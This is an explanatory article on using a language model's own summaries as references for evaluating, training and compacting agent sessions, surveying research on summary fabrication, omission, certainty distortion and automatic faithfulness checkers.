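# Using a language model's own summaries as reference points for judging, training and continuing its work

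## What it means to use a model's own summary as a reference point

A large language model is a computer system that generates text in response to text, and summarising is one of the most common tasks people give it. Developers and researchers often then use the summary as a standard. They score a longer text against it, train a model on it, or use it in place of the original once the original is gone. A summary used in any of these ways is a reference point, and the text it summarises is its source text. If the same model wrote both the summary and the outputs that the summary helps to judge, train or continue, the reference point is that model's own summary.

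Suppose a user asks a model what temperature water boils at on the summit of Mount Everest. The model replies with 600 words on air pressure, mountaineers' cooking and the history of the thermometer, and gives the boiling point as 86 °C, when it is actually about 70 °C. A developer then asks the model to summarize its reply in two sentences. It writes: "Water boils at about 86 °C on the summit because the air pressure there is roughly a third of that at sea level. Food therefore takes longer to cook."

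The developer can reasonably infer that the long reply was padded, since so little of it was needed to answer the question. But the matching figure in the summary isn't evidence that the reply was correct, because the model copied the figure from the reply. Training the model on the summary because it is brief and clear would also teach it to give the wrong temperature.

### What a summary restates, and its uses

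The most familiar source text is a document that somebody has supplied, such as a news article or a contract. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes the task as shortening a document while keeping its information. The document exists before the model reads it, and anyone who doubts the summary can check it against the original.

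In the Everest case, the source text is the model's own answer. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to measure wordiness. A model writes three shorter versions of an answer: a paraphrased summary, a selection of the most relevant sentences, and a copy with every unnecessary word removed. In response to a second prompt, a model checks whether each version keeps the meaning and all the names, dates and places. The score is based on how the lengths of these versions compare with the length of the answer. The model that shortens the answer need not be the one that wrote it, but when it is, the measure uses the model's own summaries.

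The source text for a summary can also be the record of an agent's session. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands, reading files and acting on the results, and its session record can outgrow the amount of text the model can take in at once. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes the usual remedy, called compaction, in which the model summarises its progress and a fresh context starts from that summary. *RECAP* (2026) prompts the model to list the progress and decisions so far, any constraints, the remaining steps and any data the work still needs. The system then keeps the original task, the summary and the latest step, and deletes the rest. The session record mixes text from outside the model, such as the user's instructions and the tools' output, with the model's own plans and interim conclusions.

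Any of these summaries can be used for judging, training or continuing. Judging means scoring outputs, or choosing between them, by comparing them with the summary. Training means adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that its later outputs come closer to the summary or score better against it. Continuing means carrying on with a task from the summary alone.

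A bad summary causes different problems in judging, training and continuing work, because access to the source differs. Someone who judges with a summary can usually still open the source. Training on a summary leaves its effect in the model's weights, where nobody can compare it with the source. When an agent's context is compacted into a summary, the agent has little besides that summary to work from.

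Automatic judgments of a model's output can also be used in training. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, list two such uses for automatic scores besides comparing systems. They can filter out poor training data, or serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to produce whatever scores well. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives model judges a reference answer, then uses their verdicts in training. A model trained in these ways can learn the flaws of the score or reference used to judge it.

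### Model judges and references

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, whether its own or another model's. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) formally defines it as a function that takes one or more texts and the context for the evaluation, and can return a score, label, ranking, preference or written rationale. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares model judges with code-based checks and human graders. Code is fast and repeatable but tends to reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Human graders are the standard of quality but are slow and expensive. Model judges can handle open-ended text, though Anthropic advises checking their verdicts against those of people.

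*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats for the judge's task. The judge can score a single response, say from 1 to 10, pick the better of two responses, or rate a response against a reference answer in its prompt. The guide recommends the last format particularly for factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. This advice assumes that the reference answer is more reliable than the judge's own knowledge, which is not the case when the judge wrote the reference from that knowledge.

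Evaluation that compares an output with such a text is called reference-based. The reference usually comes from people. Ito and colleagues define it as a text that can count as correct, for instance because humans wrote or validated it. Evaluators then use the output's similarity to the reference as a proxy for quality. Reference-free evaluation uses only the output and its context, such as the question or the document to summarise. It is cheaper because nobody has to write references, and it may be the only practical choice for open-ended tasks like dialogue.

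Older reference-based measures count matching words. They work well for short answers with one right wording but poorly for long ones, because two good paragraphs on the same subject may share few phrases. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gives this weakness as the reason evaluators have turned to model judges even when they have a reference answer.

A model's own summary doesn't fit neatly into either reference-based or reference-free evaluation. Ghafari and colleagues call their measure reference-free because no person has to supply a gold-standard answer, but it still compares the answer with another text. Ito and colleagues call a model-written text used this way a pseudo-reference and warn that its quality strongly affects the quality of the evaluation. However, they describe pseudo-references as coming from a simple algorithm or a model other than the one under evaluation. A model's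 own summary lacks that safeguard, and much of the later sections examines whether this matters for a given use.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary can be right in two senses. It is faithful if the source text supports everything in it, and factual if its statements are true of the world. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021) draws the line by what each sense allows: a faithful summary contains nothing from outside the source, whereas a factual one may add outside information as long as it is correct. The two come apart as soon as the source contains a mistake:

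> Source text: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 as the entrance to a world's fair in Paris."
>
> Summary: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899."

The summary is faithful to its source but false, because the tower opened in 1889. If the model had corrected the year without saying so, the summary would have been factual but no longer faithful.

True additions that the source doesn't support are sometimes welcome. Maynez and colleagues discuss a news report on the contest for mayor of London that doesn't give the year of the election. A summary that dates the election to 2016 adds a correct fact. They call such content a factual hallucination and argue for accepting it where it improves the summary, while noting that researchers had reached no consensus. The added year helps a reader who wants to learn about the election, but it is an error for a developer who wants to know what the report contained.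 Someone who uses the summary as a reference point is usually in the developer's position, because comparing outputs with a summary that contains true additions penalizes those that correctly left them out.

"Hallucination" is a loose term that can mean a failure of either kind. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) finds several overlapping classifications in use and no unified framework. "Fabrication" is narrower and means content in a summary that the source text does not support, whether or not it is true. Its counterpart, omission, is the loss of something the summary should have kept.

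### Restating an answer and answering afresh

A model that has already answered a question can be asked for a second, shorter text in two ways. It can be shown its answer and asked to summarize it, or it can be asked the question again in a new session, without seeing the first answer. The resulting texts may look similar, but they are very different as evidence.

When a model gives an answer *a* to a question *q*, a restatement *s* of that answer is a sample from *P*(*s* | *q*, *a*), which is conditioned on both the question and the answer. A fresh answer *a*′ is a sample from *P*(*a*′ | *q*), which is conditioned only on the question. If *s* is faithful, every claim in it is already in *a*, so the two agree whether *a* is true or false, and their agreement carries no information about truth. If they disagree, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the summary. A fresh answer can differ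 from *a* in its claims, and when the two answers to the Everest question give 86 °C and 70 °C, at least one of them must be wrong.

The more faithfully a model summarises, the less its summary can reveal about whether the original was correct. A model may occasionally correct a mistake while restating it, and the discrepancy would then be a useful warning, but a summary that corrects a mistake is unfaithful to the original.

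For this reason, methods for catching factual errors control what the model can see. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) proposes a procedure in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft's claims, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. If the draft contains dates for the Mexican–American War, a test question might be when that war began and ended. In the simplest version, the model writes the questions and their answers together with the draft still in view, and Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that it may then repeat the draft's errors. Their stricter versions give the answering step only the questions, and the strictest puts each question in a separate prompt. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses the same separation to build training examples. A stronger model rephrases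 the original question or changes its angle, and the model being trained answers the new question without reference to its first response.

Leaving a draft in view can cause problems besides copying. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how failed attempts in a model's input pull later attempts towards structurally similar errors, even though the model is trying to solve the problem anew. Answering "afresh" therefore has to mean answering without the first answer in the input, because telling the model to disregard it is less effective.

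A model can also use its own answer as the reference when judging, a method that *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls self-reference. The model first answers the question itself, then grades someone else's answer with its own alongside. This reference is an answer rather than a summary, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

Even a fresh answer is only partly independent. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes four ways a reviewer can be independent of the work it reviews: it has not seen the conversation that produced the work (context), it has no memory of earlier rounds of review (temporal), it is not subordinate to the producer (structural), and it is a different model (model independence). A restatement lacks even independence of context, because it is made from the answer itself. A fresh answer has independence of context but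 comes from the same weights, so it may contain the same misconceptions.

How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "confabulation" only for errors that are arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Asking again exposes these errors, but not those the model learned from its training data and repeats every time.

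### Three conditions for a reference point

Anyone who uses a model's own summary as a reference point assumes that the summary is faithful to its source, that it includes the information needed for the task, and that it doesn't contain the same errors it is used to detect.

Faithfulness is the most obvious requirement, and people can test it most directly, by comparing the summary with the source text. A fabricated detail does harm in every use. A judge relying on the summary penalises sound answers that lack the detail, and a model trained on the summary is taught to imitate it. An agent that continues its work from the summary may act on an instruction that nobody gave.

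A summary can pass that test and still be useless because of what it omits. What it must keep depends on how it will be used, so no summary is complete for every purpose. The two-sentence version of the Everest answer keeps enough for a reader who wanted the temperature, but it would be a poor reference point for judging an answer to a student who had asked how the thermometer developed. An agent's summary might record every file the agent changed but omit the most important line, the user's instruction to delete nothing without confirmation. Choosing what to keep is hardest for session records, because the summary is written before anyone knows what the agent will need. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) states formally that the compaction step cannot depend on a query that has not yet arrived, and that each further compaction can only discard more because it works on the output of the last.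 In judging, by contrast, the evaluator knows the question in advance and can ask for a summary that suits it.

The requirement about errors is harder to see because a reference point that violates it produces reassuring results. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a reference answers 80% correctly, with errors unrelated to the model's. The two agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), for a total of 74%, which makes the model look worse than it is. A weaker model that is right only 80% of the time would agree with its reference on every question if the reference made exactly the same mistakes. An evaluator who sees only the rates of agreement will prefer the weaker model.

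Medical testing has terms for this problem. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examines software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth in X-ray images. If the "correct" labels are dentists' readings of the same images, both the software and the dentist will miss a lesion that the X-ray does not show, and the evaluation will count the software's miss as a success. Alkhattab and Bokhary call such shared errors correlated errors, and they use the term incorporation bias when the result being tested is part of the standard. Judging an answer's correctness by its own restatement is a pure case of incorporation bias. They also distinguish a reference's independence from its accuracy, since a reference can have one without the other. For example, a poorly informed model may produce a new answer that is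 independent of the first and still wrong.

A model's summary can be a useful reference point even though it derives from the text it summarizes. Judging whether an answer is padded requires a shorter version of that answer, since a fresh reply to the question might be short because it covers different ground. An agent's summary likewise has to derive from the session it replaces. A shortened answer can reveal superfluous wording even if it repeats every false claim in the original, provided that the model doesn't overlook the same padding when it shortens. But it can't serve as a check on correctness, because its claims come from the original. The same limit applies in training. A model's own shortened answers may teach it brevity, but they contain no new evidence about facts such as the boiling point of water on Everest.

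## How summaries go wrong, and how often

Researchers had begun to catalogue the errors in machine-written summaries before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and later studies still use their categories. An invented news report can illustrate most of them:

> Source text: "The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane bridge to lorries, after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. Councillor Ana Reyes, who voted against the ban, warned that it might cost nearby shops some trade. Cars can still cross."

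### Contradictions and additions

Maynez and colleagues sorted fabrications into two types by where the wrong content comes from. An intrinsic error misrepresents material in the source text, and an extrinsic error adds material that nobody could infer from it. A summary that says the council closed the bridge to cars contains an intrinsic error, because the council did vote to close the bridge, but to other vehicles. Saying that the bridge is 90 years old is an extrinsic error, because the report doesn't give its age.

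Later researchers often define intrinsic errors as contradictions of the source, which is slightly narrower than the definition Maynez and colleagues used in 2020. One system in their study called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when summarising an article about another candidate for the job. They counted this as intrinsic because the system had built the phrase from terms in the article, and they objected only that the article didn't confirm it.

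Their annotators checked the one-sentence summaries that four systems of the time produced for 500 BBC articles. Depending on the system, 73–79% of the summaries contained an error, 63–72% contained an extrinsic error, and 17–20% contained an intrinsic one. Those systems were far weaker than today's models, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

Their finding about the reference summaries, which BBC journalists had written, has lasted better. The annotators found unsupported content in 77% of them, mostly additions. Each summary was the opening sentence of a news article, and such sentences often include facts that the rest of the article leaves out. The systems had trained on about 200,000 of these sentences, and Maynez and colleagues partly attribute the systems' own additions to this. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but over 90% of the systems' were false. Training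 on unfaithful references can evidently teach a model to add details without giving it the knowledge to get them right.

### Finer categories

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, classified errors by the part of the language that goes wrong. A mistake can lie within a single statement or in the link between statements, or the article may offer nothing to check the statement against. This gives seven categories, shown here with invented summaries of the bridge report:

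| Category | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | "The council voted to close the bridge to cars." | The wrong person or thing |
| Predicate | "Councillor Reyes voted for the ban." | The wrong action or relation |
| Circumstance | "The council voted on Thursday." | The wrong time, place or manner |
| Coreference | "Engineers found cracks. They then voted to close the bridge to lorries." | "They" refers to the engineers |
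| Discourse link | "Engineers found the cracks after the council's vote." | The wrong order or cause |
| Out of article | "The ban will last six months." | The source gives no duration |
| Grammar | "The bridge lorries to close council voted." | Too garbled to understand |

Generated summaries seldom contain coreference, discourse or grammar errors, so *FRSUM* (2022), which presents a method for making summaries more faithful, merges these categories into one.

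*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes unsupported passages by whether a reader would mind them. Its annotators read summaries by ten models and graded each unsupported passage as questionable, benign or unwanted. "The bridge is unsafe for lorries" would probably be questionable, since some readers would infer it from the cracks and others would object that no engineer said so. In "Lorries, which weigh far more than cars, can no longer cross", the remark about weight is benign because it is common knowledge. "The ban will last six months" is an unwanted addition.

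Whether an evaluator counts the milder grades can change how models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, ranked fourth of the ten when Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted errors, but joint seventh when they counted all three grades, because the worst error in about a fifth of its summaries was a benign addition. Counting all three grades is usually more relevant for a summary that will serve as a reference point, because even a true addition is an error there.

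The annotators also found it hard to agree on borderline cases. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and about 0 when it is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.75 for summaries that were either fully faithful or had an unwanted error, and 0.58 when summaries graded questionable were included. Before the annotators discussed their differences, it was sometimes as low as 0, although most of them were specialists in the subject.

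In *FaithBench*, the share of summaries with unwanted errors ranged from 39% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 74% for Command-R. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Bao and colleagues chose passages on which automatic detectors gave conflicting results.

### How often models fabricate

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, publishes a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarizing ordinary and difficult articles. It asks each model to summarize an article in less than a fifth of its length, using only the information in it and inferring nothing. Vectara's detector gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and the leaderboard reports the percentage that score below 0.5, which Vectara counts as hallucinated.

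In late 2025 Vectara replaced its test articles with a harder set, because the leading models' scores on the old set were close together. The new set has over 7,700 articles instead of 1,000, and some run to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual's description of how a device starts up. In the launch results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Google's newly released and much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%.

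Hallucination rates were much higher on the new set of articles than on the old one, and Vectara attributes this to the articles. Within the new set, models also hallucinated more on longer and more complex articles. A fabrication rate therefore depends on both the model and the texts, and a model that rarely fabricates when summarising short news stories may often do so when summarising a contract.

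The rates also depend on the detector, which makes mistakes. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara says it added a second leaderboard because existing detectors are limited. The new leaderboard uses a model judge that is given human-annotated examples.

A more basic limitation is that the leaderboard doesn't count omissions. Vectara reports the average length of each model's summaries and how often the model declines to write one, but not how much of the article's content the summaries keep. Maynez and colleagues pointed out that the first sentence of a document always passes a measure that checks only for support, because the document contains it. A model that copied one sentence from each article could therefore top such a ranking and still be useless as a summariser.

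When models fabricate, they seem to add information far more often than they misread the source. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, using 16 recent novels of about 100,000 tokens each. They cut the novels into passages of about 4,000 tokens and had GPT-4o list the important facts in each passage, then write questions about them. Six models read each whole novel and answered each question with a summary. GPT-4o checked every sentence of the summary against the passage behind the question. It classified each unsupported sentence as adding information absent from the source (an extrinsic error), getting an entity or relation wrong, or contradicting the source altogether.

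Of all the errors, 95% were extrinsic and 5% were intrinsic. Of the intrinsic errors, 54% were wrong relations, 45% were wrong entities, and almost none were outright contradictions.

The 95% is probably too high. GPT-4o saw only about one twenty-fifth of the average novel when it checked a sentence, so it would have classed a true detail from another chapter as coming from outside the text. The same problem affects the overall rate of unsupported sentences, which was more than 40%. Sentences that matched none of the passage's important facts lacked support most often, and the models could have invented them or taken them from elsewhere in the book. But the general pattern agrees with what Maynez and colleagues found in much weaker systems, using human annotators who could see the whole article.

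The percentages from these studies aren't directly comparable, because Deng and colleagues count sentences and Vectara counts whole summaries. If one sentence in ten contains an error, and the errors are independent, the chance that a five-sentence summary contains at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. An error rate that seems tolerable per sentence can therefore be too high for a summary used as a standard.

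### Lost facts

None of the categories so far covers what a summary leaves out. "The town council voted to close the Mill Lane bridge to lorries" is entirely faithful, but it omits the cracks, the objection and the fact that cars can still cross. To measure omission, researchers need a list of the key facts the summary should contain. Key-fact recall is the share of those facts that the summary keeps.

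In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured faithfulness and recall on the same summaries. Their 150 documents came from six fields, including news, medical literature and meetings. What counted as important varied by field, with decisions and proposals mattering in a meeting, for instance, and background and counterarguments in a news story. GPT-4o listed the facts, three models vetted the lists, and paid annotators checked the summaries.

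In English, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote summaries in which 86–89% of sentences were faithful to the source, but they kept only 50–55% of the key facts. Two open-weight models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, were about as faithful but kept fewer than 40%. These were leading models in 2024, and newer ones may do better. A short summary has to leave something out, but someone who checks only for false statements will miss the larger problem in these summaries, which is missing key facts.

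The summaries of novels lost fine details most often. Deng and colleagues sorted the facts in each passage into main themes, supporting points and fine details. Across models and types of question, the summaries kept 76–95% of the themes, 43–64% of the supporting points and 11–38% of the details. They kept fewer details from the middle of a book than from near the start or end. A good summary should drop many details, so not every missing fact is one it should have kept, but the questions were about these particular passages. The correlation between a summary's length and its recall was close to zero.

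Summaries that fabricate less can also omit more. Deng and colleagues compared a version of the Qwen model trained for step-by-step reasoning with the ordinary version, and found that the reasoning model's faithfulness was 13 percentage points higher but its recall was 7 points lower. A leaderboard that measures only hallucination would not show the drop in recall.

### Lost qualifiers and broader conclusions

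Leaving words out can make the remaining text false. "The council voted to close the Mill Lane bridge" omits only "to lorries", but it would mislead car drivers. Dropping "might" is a subtler error. The councillor warned that the ban might cost nearby shops some trade, and the summary says that it will. The summary adds no new details, and its people, places and events are all correct, so someone who checks only those could easily miss the error.

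Summaries of science often omit the words that limit a finding. If a study reports that "in a trial of 40 men over 65, the drug lowered blood pressure", the summary "The drug lowers blood pressure" turns a result about 40 older men into a claim about everyone. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. Most models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when prompted to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

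In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related error they call certainty distortion, where a rewrite that should preserve a text's meaning changes how confidently it makes a claim. In one example, a radiology report gives chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a chest X-ray finding. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause. A doctor relying on the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the radiologist had only suggested.

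They gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings, to paraphrase or to rewrite as if for *The New York Times*. The same models also received 800 sentences from radiology reports, to paraphrase or to put in simple language for a patient. A model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each original with its new version, without knowing which was which, and decided whether one expressed more certainty. If *c* stands for the certainty a text expresses, the change is

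δ = *c*(new version) − *c*(original),

and certainty distortion is the percentage of pairs in which δ is not zero:

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
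| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Journalistic style explains part of the distortion in the news task, where Claude and Gemini favoured openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". But style can't explain the distortion in the paraphrases, and when human writers wrote news versions of the same findings, these differed in certainty only 24% of the time. Belem and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't controlled, since the human writers had other goals and perhaps more context.

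Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were roughly balanced in science, but in radiology GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it. Some imbalance could arise simply because a tentative sentence has more room to become confident than a confident one has, so Belem and colleagues compared equally large groups of tentative and confident sentences. In science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50–75% of the tentative sentences more certain but only 20–50% of the confident ones less certain.

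These measurements depend on a judgment that people find difficult. When 129 annotators assessed 240 of the pairs, their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25). The model judge matched the annotators' average opinion better than a typical annotator did, but the task is still subjective. Random misjudgments would raise the overall percentages but should push δ up about as often as down, so the lean towards greater certainty is more dependable than the percentages.

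Belem and colleagues then had each model paraphrase over five rounds, with each round after the first starting from the model's own previous output. Those later rounds are the closest these studies come to a model summarizing its own work, since the original source texts were written by other people. In science, most of the distortion appeared in the first round and then levelled off, but in radiology it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty barely changed. The radiology sentences contain about three times as many words like "may" and "suggests" as the science sentences, so a model has more of them to remove in each round, but the experiment doesn't establish that this is the cause.

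Using a larger model reduces distortion only sometimes. Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 56% of the science sentences in the news task, against 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the two were almost equal when paraphrasing radiology text. The full GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-5.4 nano on news. Better prompts helped more. In the news task, adding instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original degree of certainty cut average distortion from 64% to 42%. With the instruction about certainty, the models overstated and understated certainty about equally often, but many sentences still changed.

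Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. But when Belem and colleagues set it to zero, certainty distortion rose by 9–20%, mostly because the summaries became more confident in their wording. The two studies measure different errors, so a low temperature might reduce one and increase the other.

Summarising differs from rewriting single sentences because a summary can also omit a doubtful claim entirely, so Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, with tasks that included summarising 500 academic abstracts. Among claims kept from the abstracts, 15–25% changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In radiology reports, only 2–5% of claims changed. They treat these results as preliminary because they have not validated their document-level method against human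 judgments as thoroughly as their sentence-level one. Even so, the tendency to increase certainty was stronger in the academic texts than in the single sentences.

### Which errors matter for which use

How much an error matters depends on what the summary is for. The headline "Lorry ban will hurt shops" leaves out the councillor's "might", which will harm few readers. But if a developer uses that headline as the reference for judging whether other answers are suitably cautious, an answer that drops the doubt will always match it better than one that correctly keeps the doubt, which will look evasive.

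Omissions from a summary do the most damage when a judge uses it to check whether an answer is complete. The judge will not notice when an answer leaves out a fact that the summary also lacks, and may treat that fact as padding when an answer includes it. Additions matter more when the judge expects an answer to contain every item in the summary.

When summaries are used for training, whether their errors lean the same way is likely to matter as much as how many there are. If one summary has the wrong day and another the wrong street, the mistakes share little that a model could learn. But if thousands of summaries sound more certain than their sources, training on them could make the model's answers more confident in general. A tester who checked only for wrong names and dates would miss this problem.

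An agent that continues from a summary needs details that a general reader could do without. A wrong file name is a small intrinsic error, but it can make the next command act on the wrong file, and losing a user's instruction can be worse. Summaries can also drop uncertainty, which is a particular danger in long sessions. If an agent notes that a fault "may come from the cache" and later summaries change this to "comes from the cache", the agent could spend hours trying to fix a cache that works correctly.

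## Checking a summary against the text it summarises

Reading summaries side by side with their sources is too slow when there are thousands of them, so researchers use checkers, which are automatic methods for deciding whether a source supports the claims in a summary. Fabrications and omissions need opposite comparisons. To find a fabrication, a checker takes each claim in the summary and looks for it in the source. To find an omission, it takes each important fact in the source and looks for it in the summary. This invented example contains both kinds of error:

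> Source text: "The town pool reopens on 4 May after repairs that took eight months and cost £900,000. Builders replaced the roof and the boiler. The pool opens at 7 a.m. Adults pay £5, and children under 12 swim free. All swimmers must book ahead, and children under 12 must come with an adult."
>
> Summary: "The town pool reopens on 4 May after eight months of repairs, with a new roof and new changing rooms. Adults pay £5, and children under 12 swim free."

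The summary invents the changing rooms and omits both conditions for getting in.

### Splitting the summary into claims

Many checks for fabrication start by splitting the summary into claims, meaning short statements that can each be right or wrong on their own. The pool summary makes six: the pool reopens on 4 May, the repairs took eight months, the roof is new, the changing rooms are new, adults pay £5, and children under 12 swim free. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the usual score:

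faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

The source supports five of the six claims, so the score is 5/6, or 83%. Researchers also call this precision.

The score depends heavily on the unit counted. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) counts sentences rather than claims. One of the two sentences in the pool summary contains the error about the changing rooms, so the summary scores 50%. A checker that gives one verdict on the whole summary would fail it. Counting claims locates the error most precisely, which helps someone who wants to repair the summary before using it as a reference point.

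Splitting can also introduce errors. If a model turns "children under 12 swim free" into "children swim free", the checker will reject a claim that the summary never made. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), which deals with hospital records, kept the original sentences partly because splitting can drop or alter clinical details.

Splitting a summary into separate claims seems to improve the verdicts of some checkers but not others. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compares checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries they catch and the share of good ones they accept. Random guessing scores 50%. Across four datasets, the small model Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 58% when checking whole summaries and 68% when checking separate claims, but GPT-4o fell from 77% to 73%. The prompts also differed, so splitting may not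 explain all of the change.

A checker also needs a rule for what evidence it may use. The judge in *HalluScan* may draw on general knowledge as well as the supplied text. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter. When four methods checked summaries against outside sources, human-written summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than models' summaries. Earlier studies that accepted only the original text as evidence had found models' summaries more consistent than human ones. A summary that will serve as a reference point should be checked only against the original text.

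### Testing each claim

The serious test that needs the least computing power uses an entailment model, a small language model that takes a source and a claim and estimates whether the claim follows from the source, contradicts it, or does neither. "Adults pay £5" follows from the pool notice, while "the changing rooms are new" neither follows from it nor contradicts it. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, tested 1,800 summaries of clinical trials this way on a local machine, scoring each summary by the share of its sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5.

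The choice of entailment model greatly affects how well the scores match human judgments. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tested two models on short descriptions of hotels. The older model's scores had a correlation of only 0.08 with human judgments, while those of a newer model trained on more data reached 0.67. Some methods also compare texts one sentence at a time, so they may miss the support for a claim that combines facts from several sentences. The scores can also miss selective reporting, and Williams points out that nobody has validated them for detecting it in clinical summaries. A summary that reported only a drug's benefits could pass, because every sentence in it would follow from the trial record.

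In another approach, question answering, a model writes questions about the summary, such as "What is new at the pool?", and answers each one twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The answer from the pool summary is "a roof and changing rooms", while the answer from the source is "a roof and a boiler", so the mismatch reveals that the changing rooms were made up. Song and colleagues note that such methods generally require a trained model to write and answer the questions, which makes them more elaborate than an entailment test. The question-answering methods can miss errors that no question covers, and they need a reliable way to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

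Both approaches did well on older summaries. Song and colleagues compared ten automatic measures with human faithfulness scores on more than 2,000 summaries by systems that predate ChatGPT. The entailment method correlated with the human scores at 0.83 and the better of two question-answering methods at 0.84, about the same as methods that used GPT-4. The gap between these methods and large model judges may be wider on summaries by newer models, which make subtler errors.

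Developers can also train a small model to detect fabrications. Examples with human labels are scarce, so the developers of one such checker, MiniCheck, used GPT-4 to produce faulty examples for training. HHEM-2.1-Open, a free version of the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard, has only 110 million parameters, which makes it small enough to run on every summary. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, it outperformed several much larger models that were prompted for the task rather than trained for it. Such a checker may overlook errors unlike those in its training data.

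A language model can judge summaries from instructions alone, without special training. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a prompt that asks GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a short reason and the exact words that the source doesn't support, so a person can check those words instead of rereading everything. Judges are more reliable at detecting an error than at identifying its type. Song and colleagues had GPT-4 label each sentence with one of the seven error categories described earlier, "other error" or "no error". It could tell whether a sentence contained an error with 86% balanced accuracy, but it named the right type of error only 42% of the time. With GPT-4o, these figures rose to 92% and 53%.

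Language model judges cost more than small checkers, but far less than people. Schmidtová and colleagues paid people almost £800 to mark errors in 496 hotel summaries, and spent less than $100 running each model two or three times on about 500 examples.

### Why matching words is not enough

Before any of these methods existed, researchers usually scored summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures that match the words in a summary against those in a reference summary. These measures take very little computation, but they penalise good paraphrases and ignore how the words relate to each other. Suppose the pool summary had ended, "Adults swim free, and children under 12 pay £5." That sentence gets both prices wrong, even though it uses exactly the same words as the correct version.

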